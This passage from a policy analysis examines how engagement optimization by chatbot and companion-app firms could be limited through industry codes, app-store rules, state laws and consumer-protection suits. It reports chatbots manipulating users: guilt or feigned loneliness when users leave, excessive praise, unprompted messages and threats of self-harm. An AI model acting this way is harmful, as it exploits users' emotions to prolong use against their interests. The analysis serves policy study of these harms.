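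The comparison with FINRA also makes the plan look stronger than it is. Brokers who deal with the public must by law belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a federal agency approves its rules. The AI firms first wanted federal oversight too, but that plan stalled when a draft White House order failed to win enough support. The body they now intend to create would have no government oversight, and nobody has said what it could do to a member that broke its rules. Still, if it certified auditors to examine models and internal tests, they could in principle check whether a firm had kept a promise about a training signal, which users cannot do.

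### The Children's Advertising Review Unit

Engle cites CARU, which has judged advertising to children since 1974, as proof that self-regulation can work. Its staff look for breaches by watching television commercials, visiting websites and using apps made for children, and they also take complaints. When they suspect that an ad or a data practice breaks CARU's guidelines, they write to the company and ask it to respond. CARU then decides the case, recommends changes where it finds a breach, and publishes the result. A company that disagrees can appeal to a panel of the National Advertising Review Board.

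CARU cannot fine anyone. If a company refuses to take part or to make the changes, CARU can refer it to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. A referral can have serious consequences. CARU referred Musical.ly, the video app that later became part of TikTok, and in 2019 the company paid $5.7 million to settle FTC charges that it had illegally collected children's personal data.

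The advertising industry's self-regulatory system, which includes CARU, has long reported that well over 90% of companies comply with its decisions. The figure covers only companies whose conduct the system has already examined, so it doesn't show how many ads for children break the guidelines unnoticed. A company may also lose little by changing a commercial whose campaign is nearly over.

CARU's method could work for a chatbot's visible features, since staff could open a companion app, say goodbye and record the reply. It would not show them the company's metrics or training signals.

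The FTC's backing also strengthens CARU's decisions mainly where the conduct already breaks federal law, as deceptive advertising and collecting young children's data without their parents' consent do. No comparable federal rule forbids firms from tuning chatbots for longer conversations. A code could partly make up for this, because a firm that publicly adopted it and then secretly broke it might be deceiving its customers, which the FTC can pursue. But the agency would have to choose to bring the case, and Engle and colleagues reported that its leaders have consistently said it will not be an AI regulator. They also took its continuing study of chatbots and children as a sign that enforcement was unlikely soon.

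### The Entertainment Software Rating Board

The American video game industry created the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) in 1994, after Senate hearings on violent games in which lawmakers threatened regulation. The ESRB assigns age ratings, such as M for players aged 17 and over, and lists the content that led to each rating.

For a game sold in a box, the publisher fills in a questionnaire and submits video of the most extreme content, including content that players are unlikely to reach. Trained raters watch the video and recommend a rating. After release, ESRB staff play some games to check what the publisher disclosed. If the publisher left out something important, the ESRB can change the rating, require new labels or a recall, and fine the publisher up to $1 million. Most games sold only as downloads are rated automatically from the publisher's questionnaire answers, and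 staff can correct the ratings later.

Publishers accept this because they need a rating to sell their games. Sony, Microsoft and Nintendo require one on their consoles, and most large retailers won't stock an unrated game. In 2005 players found a way to unlock a hidden sex scene in *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas*. The ESRB changed the rating from M to Adults Only, and major retailers removed the game from their shelves. The publisher, Take-Two, stopped making that version and lost sales on one of the best-selling games of its time. The FTC brought its own case later, but the retailers' decision had already hurt Take-Two more.

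Retailers also became much better at enforcing the ratings. When the FTC sent unaccompanied teenagers aged 13 to 16 to buy M-rated games, 85% succeeded in 2000, compared with 13% in the survey published in 2013. This is stronger evidence than CARU's compliance rate because a government agency collected it, and the buyers tested ordinary shops rather than companies already singled out by a complaint. However, the surveys measure whether shops enforce the ratings and provide little evidence about whether publishers disclose everything to the raters.

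The ESRB is a less encouraging model for engagement limits than these numbers suggest. It tells buyers what a game contains but doesn't stop publishers from making games as hard to put down as they like. When loot boxes, which sell players a random prize, became controversial, the ESRB introduced a label for in-game purchases and later a more specific one for random items, but publishers could keep selling loot boxes. A chatbot is also harder to rate than a game, since its replies differ from user to user and can change with every update.

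Apple and Google control the app stores on phones and could require chatbot apps to comply with a code, as Sony requires ratings for games on its consoles. No company has similar control over chatbots that people open in a web browser.

### When self-regulation works

The best-known test of self-regulation comes from the chemical industry. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical companies feared new laws, and in 1989 their trade association launched Responsible Care, which committed members to codes of practice on matters such as pollution and plant safety. Members reported their own progress, and the association did not punish those that fell behind.

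In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared chemical firms that had joined an industry self-regulation program with firms that had not. They used federal records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, weighted each chemical by toxicity, and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join. After the program began, members improved more slowly than non-members.

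This compares firms that chose to join with firms that did not, so the program may not have caused the difference. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to separate the program's effect from the kind of firm that joins. Using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants outside the program. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase equals roughly four years of lost progress.

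In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), the same two economists reached a much more favorable result on safety: they estimated that Responsible Care cut the likelihood of accidents by more than two-thirds. One plausible reason is that an explosion destroys the owner's property and makes the news, while somewhat higher emissions cost the owner little and attract less attention. If so, a chatbot code without penalties might do more to prevent suicides, which lead to lawsuits, than to stop a design that keeps millions of people talking for an extra twenty minutes a night.

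Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, asked what makes firms carry out such commitments. They studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. The Environmental Protection Agency offered lower penalties to facilities that looked for their own violations, reported them and fixed them. Short and Toffel treated accepting this offer as a commitment to self-regulate and examined whether compliance then improved.

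Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to follow through on their commitments to self-regulate if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. Facilities were less likely to follow through if they had committed under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor record of compliance. The researchers concluded that self-regulation cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

Both lines of research concern factories, whose emissions and violations an inspector can measure, while a chatbot firm's internal metrics are harder to check. The research still gives reason to be cautious about which firms would join a chatbot code and why. Engle and colleagues counted more than 25 private lawsuits over harms linked to chatbots, and Kentucky sued Character.AI's developer in January 2026. A firm facing such lawsuits has a strong motive to join a code in order to look responsible, much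 as heavy polluters had a motive to join Responsible Care. Short and Toffel's findings suggest that such a firm is also among the least likely to keep its commitments unless someone inspects it.

In the two-firm game, Responsible Care corresponds to an expected fine of zero. A chatbot code with heavy fines could also fail if membership brings a firm no customers, app store access or protection in court, because the firm can then leave to avoid the fines.

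### The limits that antitrust law sets

An industry code is an agreement between competitors, and American antitrust law forbids such agreements if they unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some kinds outright, such as price fixing. They judge most others under the "rule of reason," weighing how much an agreement harms competition against how much it promotes it.

An antitrust enforcer could be suspicious of an agreement like the one in the two-firm game. Firms that agree to restrain themselves earn 10 each instead of 7, and members of a price-fixing cartel also agree because it makes them richer. Any difference lies in the effect on users. A code that stops chatbots from pressuring people to stay may make every product better, but one that stops firms from improving memory or personalization because users like them too much may make the products worse.

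Good intentions are a weak defense in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, whose members had agreed not to bid against each other on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that the society could not defend the agreement by claiming that competition itself was dangerous.

Television offers a closer parallel to engagement limits. The National Association of Broadcasters' voluntary code limited advertising minutes per hour. The Justice Department sued in 1979, arguing that the code reduced the supply of advertising time and so raised its price. In 1982 a federal judge struck down a related rule against advertising multiple products in one short commercial and left the limits on minutes to be decided at trial. The association settled and abandoned its advertising rules. Viewers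 may well have preferred fewer commercials, but advertisers paid for the airtime. A joint cap on ads in chatbots, or on the hours of use that create space for them, could face the same objection.

This would also be a bad time for chatbot firms to raise the question. AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption to coordinate a slowdown in AI development. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging," according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, questioned the sincerity of firms that seek both safety rules and exemptions. A lawsuit already accuses four companies of coordinating to slow development, possibly harming paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic,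 OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Cohere's chief executive has accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

Those disputes concern the pace of AI development, and a rule about how a chatbot says goodbye would restrain competition much less. Antitrust specialists also see room for cooperation. Most of the experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special exemption for safety agreements, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells firms in advance whether it would challenge a plan. One thought a standard-setting organization could address safety within existing law, but another warned that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that shut out competitors. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety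 Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests.

Standard-setting bodies stay within antitrust law largely through their procedures. They let outsiders take part so that the biggest firms can't write the rules alone, and they base each rule on evidence of a problem. They also hear appeals and keep prices, output and launch plans out of the discussion. When a maker of steel electrical pipe packed a safety association's meeting with people recruited to vote against plastic pipe, the Supreme Court refused in 1988 to shield the company from antitrust liability. A 2004 statute protects standard-setting bodies that register with the government from triple damages, but it doesn't protect the companies that take part.

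BBB National Programs has invited a mix of child psychologists, consumer groups and companies, which fits this pattern well. Its safeguards could probably forbid chatbots from threatening self-harm when a user leaves, because such a ban takes away no legitimate way of competing. A joint limit on daily minutes for adults would be much riskier. A ban on training chatbots to raise return rates falls between the two. It would also be hard to police, because each firm needs to know that its rivals comply, but competitors who share test results and growth targets risk an antitrust suit. An independent auditor could read those records and publish only whether each firm had passed.

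## The view that app stores can enforce limits

Apple and Google could avoid most of this antitrust problem by acting separately. Each can set conditions for the apps in its store, as console makers do for games, without any agreement among the chatbot firms. Apple's App Store is the only one on iPhones in most countries, and Google Play is the main source of apps on Android phones outside China. Together, the two companies decide which chatbot apps most mobile users can easily install.

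A store can also change the rules for all rivals at once. Apple gave developers until 12 January 2027 to declare whether each of their apps offers dating or a virtual companion with romantic or sexual content, in a notice alongside *Siri AI is now open to all developers* (2026). A firm that complies with such a rule gives up little to its competitors, because they must comply too.

App stores can punish a breach severely. Apple can remove the app and close the developer's account, and it reports closing more than 193,000 accounts for fraud and abuse last year. In the harsher version of the two-firm game, the fine had to exceed 24 to deter a firm with a one-in-four risk of detection. That is two periods' profit for a firm that optimizes while its rival holds back, or half a year's profit if a period is a quarter. A firm that earns most of its money through phones could lose that much from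 a long removal from both stores. It is much less certain that the stores could detect a breach or would want to punish one.

### What the stores' rules cover

The February 2026 version of Apple's *App Review Guidelines* makes developers responsible for what their chatbots produce when those chatbots run outside the downloaded app. Developers must filter objectionable material, give users a way to report it, and use verified or declared ages to keep minors away from anything above the app's age rating. Apple has since tightened the guidelines. Mendes (2026), in *Apple’s new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification*, reported changes on 16 October that require apps to prevent and remove sexual images of real people made without their consent, including AI-generated ones.

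Google Play has similar rules. Its *AI-Generated Content* policy covers apps in which talking to a chatbot is a central feature. The policy holds developers responsible for ensuring that these apps don't produce content that is offensive, exploits children, or can deceive users, and it requires a way to report offensive replies from inside the app. *Ensuring Safety in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (Aquino, 2026), written for Google Play, is about AI-generated intimate images, the same problem that Apple addressed in October.

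Apple's rule on companions is more specific than Google's. Apps with a virtual companion that engages users in sexual or romantic content will carry a minimum rating of 18+. Google's *Policy announcement* (2025) introduced a requirement to block minors from apps with dating, matchmaking or real-money gambling, but it did not list simulated partners.

Apple's rule on manipulation is the closest either store comes to addressing engagement. Apple tells developers that apps should never "prey on users" or "engage in any other manipulative practices," and its examples are unwanted purchases, forced data sharing and tricky price increases. Apple could read the rule to cover a companion chatbot that threatens suicide when its user tries to leave, but a developer couldn't tell from the text where persuasion becomes manipulation.

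| Practice | Closest Apple rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pleading or guilt when a user says goodbye | No "manipulative practices" | Possibly forbidden, but Apple gives no such example |
| Rewards for daily logins | Subscribers must get what they paid for without having to check in; apps may reward other actions | Mostly allowed |
| Messages that the chatbot sends first | Promotional notifications need consent and a way to opt out | Allowed with consent, and "I miss you" may not count as promotion |
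| A romantic persona | Minimum rating of 18+ | Allowed for adults |
| Training on return rate or conversation length | None | Allowed |

So neither store limits engagement optimization itself. Google opens its AI policy by noting that developers may be adding generative models "to increase engagement and improve user experience."

*Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined five companion apps with large user bases on Google Play: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. A researcher followed a script through each app, before and after paying, and colleagues marked every design that served the company at the user's expense. All five apps had designs that promoted engagement or spending. When the researcher closed a chat, HiWaifu showed a pop-up suggesting similar characters. Linky sent unprompted messages from strangers and offered slot-machine games.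 The study didn't test compliance with Google's rules, and it covered only the Android versions. But these were among the most popular apps of their kind, so Google is unlikely to have overlooked them.

### The age ratings on ChatGPT

Apple bases an app's age rating on the developer's answers to a questionnaire about the app's content and features. ChatGPT was rated 12+ and later 13+. Apple replaced its 12+ tier with 13+ in 2025, so the change need not reflect a new judgement about the chatbot. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), eight state attorneys general now cite both ratings in lawsuits as part of a false appearance of safety.

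Apple was once stricter with a much smaller developer. MacRumors' *Apple Seemingly Restricting Generative AI Apps to 17+ or Older* (2023) relayed a report that Apple had held up an update to BlueMail, an email app, because it used ChatGPT to help write messages. Apple asked the developer to raise the rating from 4+ to 17+ or filter the content. ChatGPT's own app later received the lower rating. The two decisions may be consistent, since OpenAI filters ChatGPT's replies, but they show how much discretion Apple has.

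The new 18+ rule will leave developers with a similar choice. A general assistant may play a romantic partner if a user asks it to, and its developer must decide whether that counts as a feature. If the developer declares it, the app would lose its teenage users. Even an accurate rating would cover only what a teenager might encounter in the app, not whether the firm had trained the chatbot to keep users talking.

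### App Tracking Transparency

Apple's strongest precedent is App Tracking Transparency, introduced in April 2021. Every iPhone has an advertising identifier, a code that apps could previously read unless the user had switched it off. If someone saw an ad on Facebook and later bought the product in a shop's app, both apps could report the same code, and Facebook could tell the advertiser that the ad had worked. Apps must now show a system prompt asking for permission before they track a user across other companies' apps and websites. If the user refuses, the phone returns a string of zeros instead of the code. Apple also forbids developers to withhold features from people who refuse.

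Apple didn't have to rely on developers' promises about the identifier itself, because its operating system held the code and could refuse to release it. In February 2022 Meta's finance chief estimated that the change would cost the company about $10 billion in sales that year, or roughly 8% of its 2021 revenue. That figure may be too high, because Meta was also facing competition from TikTok and had reason to blame Apple for its problems. Meta's revenue fell by 1% in 2022, then grew by 16% in 2023 after it had rebuilt much of its ad technology to rely less on the missing data.

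*Goodbye Tracking?* (Konrad Kollnig, Anastasia Shuba and colleagues, 2022) compared versions of 1,759 British iPhone apps from before and after the change. Apple's system blocked access to the identifier, but the average number of tracking tools inside the apps stayed about the same. Some apps also combined other details of the phone into a substitute identifier, which Apple forbids. Apple could enforce the rule much more effectively where its software controlled access than where it depended on developers to comply.

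The precedent is also weaker for chatbots than for advertising. App Tracking Transparency restricts linking data from different companies, but it doesn't stop a company from learning from what people do inside its own app. A chatbot firm that trains on its own users' conversations doesn't need data from other companies.

### Privacy labels and loot-box odds

Apple took a different approach with privacy labels, which have appeared on App Store pages since December 2020. They list the data an app collects, but developers write them. In the same study, Kollnig and colleagues found that 22% of apps claimed to collect no data. Of those, 80% contained at least one tracking tool, and 69% contacted a known tracking company's servers when first opened. An app may contain a tracking tool without using it, so the 69% figure is better evidence that labels were wrong. Inaccurate labels were more common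 among less popular apps.

Apple also requires developers to disclose the odds for loot boxes before players buy them. *What Are the Odds?* (Leon Xiao, Laura Henderson and Philip Newall, 2023) checked 75 of the highest-grossing iPhone games with loot boxes in Britain. Only 64% disclosed any odds, and just one game displayed them automatically on the purchase page. An earlier study found that 95.6% disclosed odds in China, where the law required it. Neither figure shows whether the published odds were accurate.

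Google Play has had similar trouble with labels. In *Beneath the Label* (2023), Xiao checked 100 popular games on the store known to contain loot boxes. Developers were supposed to disclose them in the age-rating questionnaire, which would have put a warning on the game's page, but 71 had no warning.

The loot-box results are more worrying for engagement limits than the privacy-label results. More than a third of the games broke Apple's clear rule on disclosing odds. Checking a privacy label takes technical work, but anyone could see that the odds were missing by opening the game. The games were also some of the most profitable in Apple's store, so reviewers were unlikely to overlook them.

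### What a store could enforce on chatbots

An app store has the most control over features that depend on the phone's operating system. Apple and Google could require a separate permission for messages that a chatbot initiates, or cap the number a companion app may send in a day. The phone would block messages that lacked permission or exceeded the cap, as it blocks apps from reading the advertising identifier when a user opts out of tracking.

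Apple's newest operating systems have Time Allowances, which let parents manage how long children spend in categories such as entertainment, games and social media. Because the phone measures the time, a developer can't understate it. But these categories may miss chatbots. Apple defines social media features by the sharing of users' content through a feed or something similar, which a private conversation with a chatbot lacks, and the App Store lists ChatGPT as a productivity app. Apple could close that gap by adding a category for chatbots, but parents would still have to choose to set a limit, and the limit wouldn't restrict how a firm trains its models or which metrics it uses.

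App stores can't control training, because it happens on the firm's own servers. A firm can replace the model behind its chatbot without sending Apple a new version of the app. In October Apple restated its ban on apps that change after approval, but that rule covers hidden features, and a chatbot retrained to make users return more often has the same features as before. A reviewer with a test account might notice the chatbot manipulating users who say goodbye, but would probably miss it if the firm was testing this on only a tenth of its users. If Apple asked firms to declare that they don't train for engagement, it would have to take their word for it, as it does with privacy labels.

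A more promising rule would require each chatbot firm to supply a certificate from an independent auditor who had examined its test reports and staff targets. Apple already requires outside approval for some apps, such as a government license for gambling apps in Brazil and an independent ethics board's approval for apps that conduct health research on people. With an auditor's certificate, the store would not need to understand how a chatbot was trained, and no large firm could escape the audit by declining to join an industry code. But neither store has proposed this rule, and the industry body that might certify such auditors doesn't exist yet.

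### Why the stores might not act

A firm whose app is removed from the stores can still reach people through the web. Apple says in its guidelines that developers who dislike its rules still have another option, because "there is always the open Internet," and ChatGPT and Character.AI both work in a browser. Removal also leaves the app on phones that already have it, and an old copy can keep working for a long time because the firm improves the model on its own servers. The firm would still lose new downloads, and a website is easier to forget than an icon on the home screen.

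Other app stores weaken Apple's control over iPhone apps but don't end it. Apple now allows these stores in the European Union, Japan and Brazil. Under its guidelines for Europe and Japan, it still checks the apps they distribute and applies its rules on manipulative practices and honest age-rating answers.

Apple and Google both have a financial reason not to limit engagement. Apple's standard commission on digital purchases is 30%, falling to 15% for subscriptions after their first year. At those rates, a $9.99 monthly subscription to a companion app earns Apple about $3 a month in the first year and $1.50 a month after that, for as long as the user stays subscribed. Apple also takes a commission on the virtual currency that some companion apps sell. It earns no commission on free chat, so its financial interest is more in how much users spend than in how long they chat. Regulators are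 reducing that interest in some countries, and in 2026 Apple cut its standard rate to 25% in China and 26% in Taiwan. Google has a further incentive because it sells advertising inside apps.

Apple has also given some developers a mild incentive not to limit engagement. According to 9to5Mac, its June 2026 guidelines allow it to remove certain kinds of app if they "do not attract customers." An app can attract customers without prolonging their visits, but a developer who fears removal is unlikely to make the app easier to leave.

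Google and Apple both make chatbots themselves: Google has Gemini, and Apple has a rebuilt Siri that comes with the phone. Apple limits some uses of Siri AI each day and plans to charge for additional use. A rule that restrained other companies' chatbots could therefore help Apple's, and regulators would notice. France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million in 2025 over how it implemented App Tracking Transparency. Under agreements with European authorities, Apple is now changing the permission prompt, and in five countries, including France and Germany, developers can use only the new version.

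The stores' treatment of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, suggests that they are also reluctant to act against large firms. In January 2026, people used Grok to make sexualized images of real women and minors and posted them on Musk's social network, X. Three senators asked Apple and Google to remove both apps until the company fixed the problem, but the apps stayed in the stores that month. When the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, reported later in January that the stores carried dozens of apps for making such images, Apple removed 28 of them. The cases differ, since Grok has many other uses. Apple may also have pressed xAI in private, and removing Grok would have been legally risky because xAI was already suing Apple for allegedly favoring ChatGPT. Still, a store would find it hardest to remove the apps of the firms with the most users, and a limit on engagement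 matters most at those firms.

### Laws that make stores check ages

Some American states have passed laws rather than wait for the stores to act. Utah passed the first App Store Accountability Act in March 2025. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Utah First State to Amend its App Store Accountability Act* lists similar laws in Texas, Louisiana and Alabama, and a modified version in California.

Texas requires stores to verify every user's age and to get a parent's consent before anyone under 18 downloads an app or buys something in it. Developers must state which of four age groups their app suits. Apple has applied the law to new accounts in Texas since 4 June 2026. Parents can withdraw consent later. Developers can ask Apple for a user's age group, so a chatbot firm that has promised to keep minors out would no longer have to rely on the birth date a teenager types in. The law does nothing to limit engagement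 for adults. For minors, parents must consent again after a significant change to an app, but Apple lets developers decide what is significant, and a firm could easily conclude that retraining its chatbot for longer conversations doesn't count.

The Texas law is in force while courts decide whether it is constitutional. Cobler and Nguyen (2026), in *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect*, report that a federal judge blocked the law in December 2025 because he found that it probably violated the First Amendment. He compared the law to making every bookstore check customers' ages at the door. In late May the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let Texas enforce it during the appeal, and on 6 July the Supreme Court declined to intervene. Sellers (2026), in *A court is weighing whether Texas can require age checks*, reported in August that the outcome may depend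 on how the law defines app stores. The Fifth Circuit does not appear to have ruled on the appeal yet.

While a trade association was challenging Utah's App Store Act, the state postponed the law's main duties until 6 May 2027 and took enforcement away from its attorney general. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, only minors injured by a violation, or their parents or guardians, can now sue. The association dropped its case in April 2026 because it had sued only the attorney general. McDermott's *Effort to invalidate original Utah App Store Act voluntarily dismissed* suggests that companies may have to wait for a private lawsuit before they can challenge the law again.

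California's version requires less of the stores. From January 2027, whoever sets up a device will enter the user's age or birth date, and the operating system will pass an age bracket to apps that request it. The law doesn't require a parent to approve each download, and it doesn't require proof of age, so a teenager who sets up her own phone can still claim to be an adult.

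## The view that only statutes and courts bind

States can also regulate chatbot firms directly rather than through the app stores. Supporters of this approach expect firms to drop a voluntary limit once it becomes expensive, unless a court or regulator can punish them for doing so. In 2023, Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, was already calling for legal limits on chatbots designed to seem human.

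Fraser and colleagues compare companion chatbot firms to polluters. The firms earn money from long conversations and emotional reliance, while users, their families and public services bear any distress and isolation that follow. This matches the version of the two-firm game in which each firm earns 11 when both optimize, so only an outside penalty can produce restraint.

Fraser and colleagues think that OpenAI's own rules deal with unhealthy relationships better than any of the laws they studied. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, ChatGPT should respect users' ties to other people and avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs. OpenAI also treats emotional reliance on the chatbot as a warning sign, and it has built systems that move users in severe distress to a less emotive model. But outsiders can't see how OpenAI identifies risks or how consistently it applies its rules, and nobody can compel the company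 to follow them.

### What American statutes limit

JCOTS counted about 100 chatbot bills in 34 states in 2026, of which 16 had become law by the end of July. Engle and colleagues counted nine laws in May, but they included only those on chatbots and mental health. Most of the new laws deal mainly with suicide and with telling users they are talking to a machine, but some also limit engagement.

California's SB 243 relies on break reminders. According to Perkins Coie's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect* (2026), since 1 January 2026 a firm that knows a user is a minor must remind her to take a break at least every three hours of continuing use. A teenager who chats for two and three-quarter hours every night would never see a reminder. Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026) adds that the law doesn't specify how long a pause must be to restart the three-hour count. Because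 the duty applies only when the firm actually knows the user's age, the firm has a reason not to find out. OpenAI had introduced break reminders in ChatGPT in August 2025, so on this point the law required little of it.

SB 243 covers a wide range of products. It exempts chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, so Fraser and colleagues conclude that it appears to apply to ChatGPT. They are less sure that New York's law does, because it exempts tools "primarily designed and marketed for" such purposes. New York requires that users, including adults, be notified every three hours that the chatbot isn't human. People can know this and still become attached, so Fraser and colleagues expect such notices to help only some users.

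Washington, Oregon and Idaho have gone further by forbidding particular ways of keeping minors engaged. None of these three laws is in force yet.

| Law | Limit on engagement, for minors | Who can enforce it | Penalty | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Break reminder every three hours | Injured users | $1,000 per violation, or actual damages if greater | January 2026 |
| Washington HB 2225 | No manipulative engagement techniques | The attorney general, and people who lose money or property | Civil penalties or damages under the state's consumer law | January 2027 |
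| Oregon SB 1546 | No rewards meant to maximize time, no guilt at goodbye, break reminder every three hours | Injured users | $1,000 per violation, or actual damages if greater | January 2027 |
| Idaho S 1297 | No rewards at unpredictable intervals to increase engagement | The attorney general | $1,000 per violation up to $500,000, or actual damages if greater | July 2027 |

Washington's list of forbidden techniques is the longest. An earlier version of the law, Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), includes prompting a minor to return for emotional support, excessive praise meant to prolong use, and feigned loneliness when the minor tries to leave. Researchers have documented several of these practices on companion apps. A firm must take "reasonable measures" to prevent them. Reason Foundation's *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important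 details open-ended* (2026) objected that such terms are vague and called for requirements that firms can test against product features. The objection has some merit, since a developer can check whether a chatbot pleads with users to stay but can't easily check whether its praise is excessive.

Enforcement in Washington State will probably depend on the attorney general, because the state's consumer law lets private citizens sue only over injury to their business or property. A teenager whom a chatbot persuades to stay up until three in the morning usually has no such injury.

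Oregon's ban depends partly on the firm's purpose. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) forbids a system of "rewards or affirmations" whose purpose is to reinforce behavior or maximize the time a minor spends with the chatbot. Suppose a firm trains a companion to make users send another message, and the companion learns to flatter them. A teenager's lawyer could argue that the flattery is a system of affirmations and demand the training records to prove its purpose. No court has considered this argument, but of these four laws, Oregon's comes closest to regulating a training signal.

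However, the Oregon law covers fewer products than California's. It applies to systems designed to simulate a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics and keeping up a personal dialogue. A general assistant that never asked such questions might not be covered.

Idaho's rule is much easier to avoid. Idaho Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1297* (2026) bans points and similar rewards only if they come at unpredictable intervals, as a slot machine's do, so a firm could still give out points at eight every morning. The $500,000 cap equals about an hour and a half of ChatGPT's advertising revenue at the early December rate. KIVI-TV reported that a Google representative testified for the bill because it would set consistent safety standards across the industry. Google could support such a mild law without giving up much, but a statute, like an app-store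 rule, has the advantage of binding rivals too.

Private lawsuits could cost firms more. At Character.AI's price of $9.99 a month, a $1,000 award is more than a subscriber pays in eight years. Baker Botts' *Oregon SB 1546* advises companies that the right to sue for fixed damages changes their choice from "monitor and respond" to "prevent or pay." A firm's total exposure depends on how many users sue and whether each manipulative message counts as a separate violation.

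California legislators have proposed a much stricter law. *SB 1119* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) describes the bill as of 1 July, after the state Senate had passed it 39–0. By default, a child could use a companion chatbot for no more than an hour per conversation and two hours a day, and only a parent could change these limits. Firms would also have to prevent "excessively sycophantic" replies, and the bill defines sycophancy as validating users with the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement. Prosecutors could seek up to $15,000 per child for an intentional violation.

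### Australia's code and China's rules

In Australia, companies drafted an industry code that the eSafety Commissioner had to approve and can enforce with fines of up to A$49.9 million. Providers must assess the risk that their chatbots will produce restricted material, such as sexual content or encouragement of self-harm, and must check users' ages where the risk is high. They must also handle complaints, employ safety staff and report to the commissioner each year.

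Fraser and colleagues consider this the best balanced approach they studied, though one of the researchers holds an honorary advisory post with the commissioner. They acknowledge that the code contains few explicit measures on relationships. A firm could block all restricted material and still train its chatbot to maximize return visits. The commissioner can issue guidance on how firms should assess risks, which might eventually cover dependence. In October 2025, before the code applied to chatbots, she used separate powers to make four companion firms, including Character.AI's developer and Chai Research, explain how they protected children.

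China's approach addresses engagement more directly. In December 2025 its internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities and interact emotionally with users. The draft barred providers from having a design goal of replacing social contact or inducing dependence. It required a reminder for both adults and children after two hours of continuous use, and an easy way to leave companion services. Regulators could order a provider to correct violations and suspend the service if it refused. Unlike the American break reminders, a ban on a design goal covers the choice of training signals and metrics. But regulators would need internal records to prove what the goal was.

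### How consumer law enforces a voluntary promise

Consumer-protection law can make a promise enforceable even if no statute required the firm to make it. The FTC and the states can generally act against a company whose statement is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them, usually without proving that the company meant to deceive anyone. No law required Snapchat to make messages disappear, but in 2014 the FTC accused the company of falsely claiming that they would, when recipients had simple ways to save them.

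OpenAI's statement "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT" describes what the company is doing now, and it could be false. If internal reports showed OpenAI choosing between versions of ChatGPT by session length, a state could argue that the company was deceiving customers. OpenAI's August 2025 statement that it cares more about other things would be much harder to disprove.

Anthropic's pledge raises a different problem because it concerns future conduct. Breaking such a promise usually counts as deception only if the company never intended to keep it. Anthropic also reserved the right to change its approach if it explained why. A state could sue if Anthropic secretly accepted money to recommend products in Claude's answers, but probably couldn't if Anthropic announced a new ad-supported tier.

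Deception law therefore punishes a firm for secretly breaking a limit but not for openly repealing it. That is still useful for promises about metrics and training signals, where a secret breach is the main danger. Users who care about the limit would at least learn when it ends.

Prosecutors can also obtain evidence that users never see. According to theinnovationattorney's *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, 42 state attorneys general served OpenAI with a subpoena on 12 June 2026 for documents on subjects including user engagement and retention, model specifications and sycophancy. OpenAI can contest a subpoena in court, but it can't ignore one as it could a journalist's question.

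State law also carries a more immediate threat of fines, because many states can seek civil penalties for a first violation. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. Its settlement with Snapchat, for example, included no fine but required 20 years of outside privacy monitoring.

### The suits of 14 October 2026

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI under their consumer-protection laws. Each filed in its own courts, but the suits share lawyers and long passages of text. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want civil penalties, damages and orders requiring changes to ChatGPT.

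The states' main charge is that OpenAI falsely presented ChatGPT as safe. Bernard and Hendrix list the harms the states describe, including encouragement of suicide and violence, dangerous medical advice and reinforcement of delusions. The states argue that OpenAI knew of such dangers and hid them by appearing responsible. They cite, for example, OpenAI's pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research, which they say it didn't fulfil.

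That example helps in judging promises about engagement because nobody outside OpenAI could see how it divided its computing power, just as outsiders cannot see which metrics a firm uses to decide on a launch. If a court treats the broken pledge as deceptive, lawyers could make the same argument about a promise not to optimize for time spent. But the states offer the pledge as only part of their case, so they could win without the court ruling on it.

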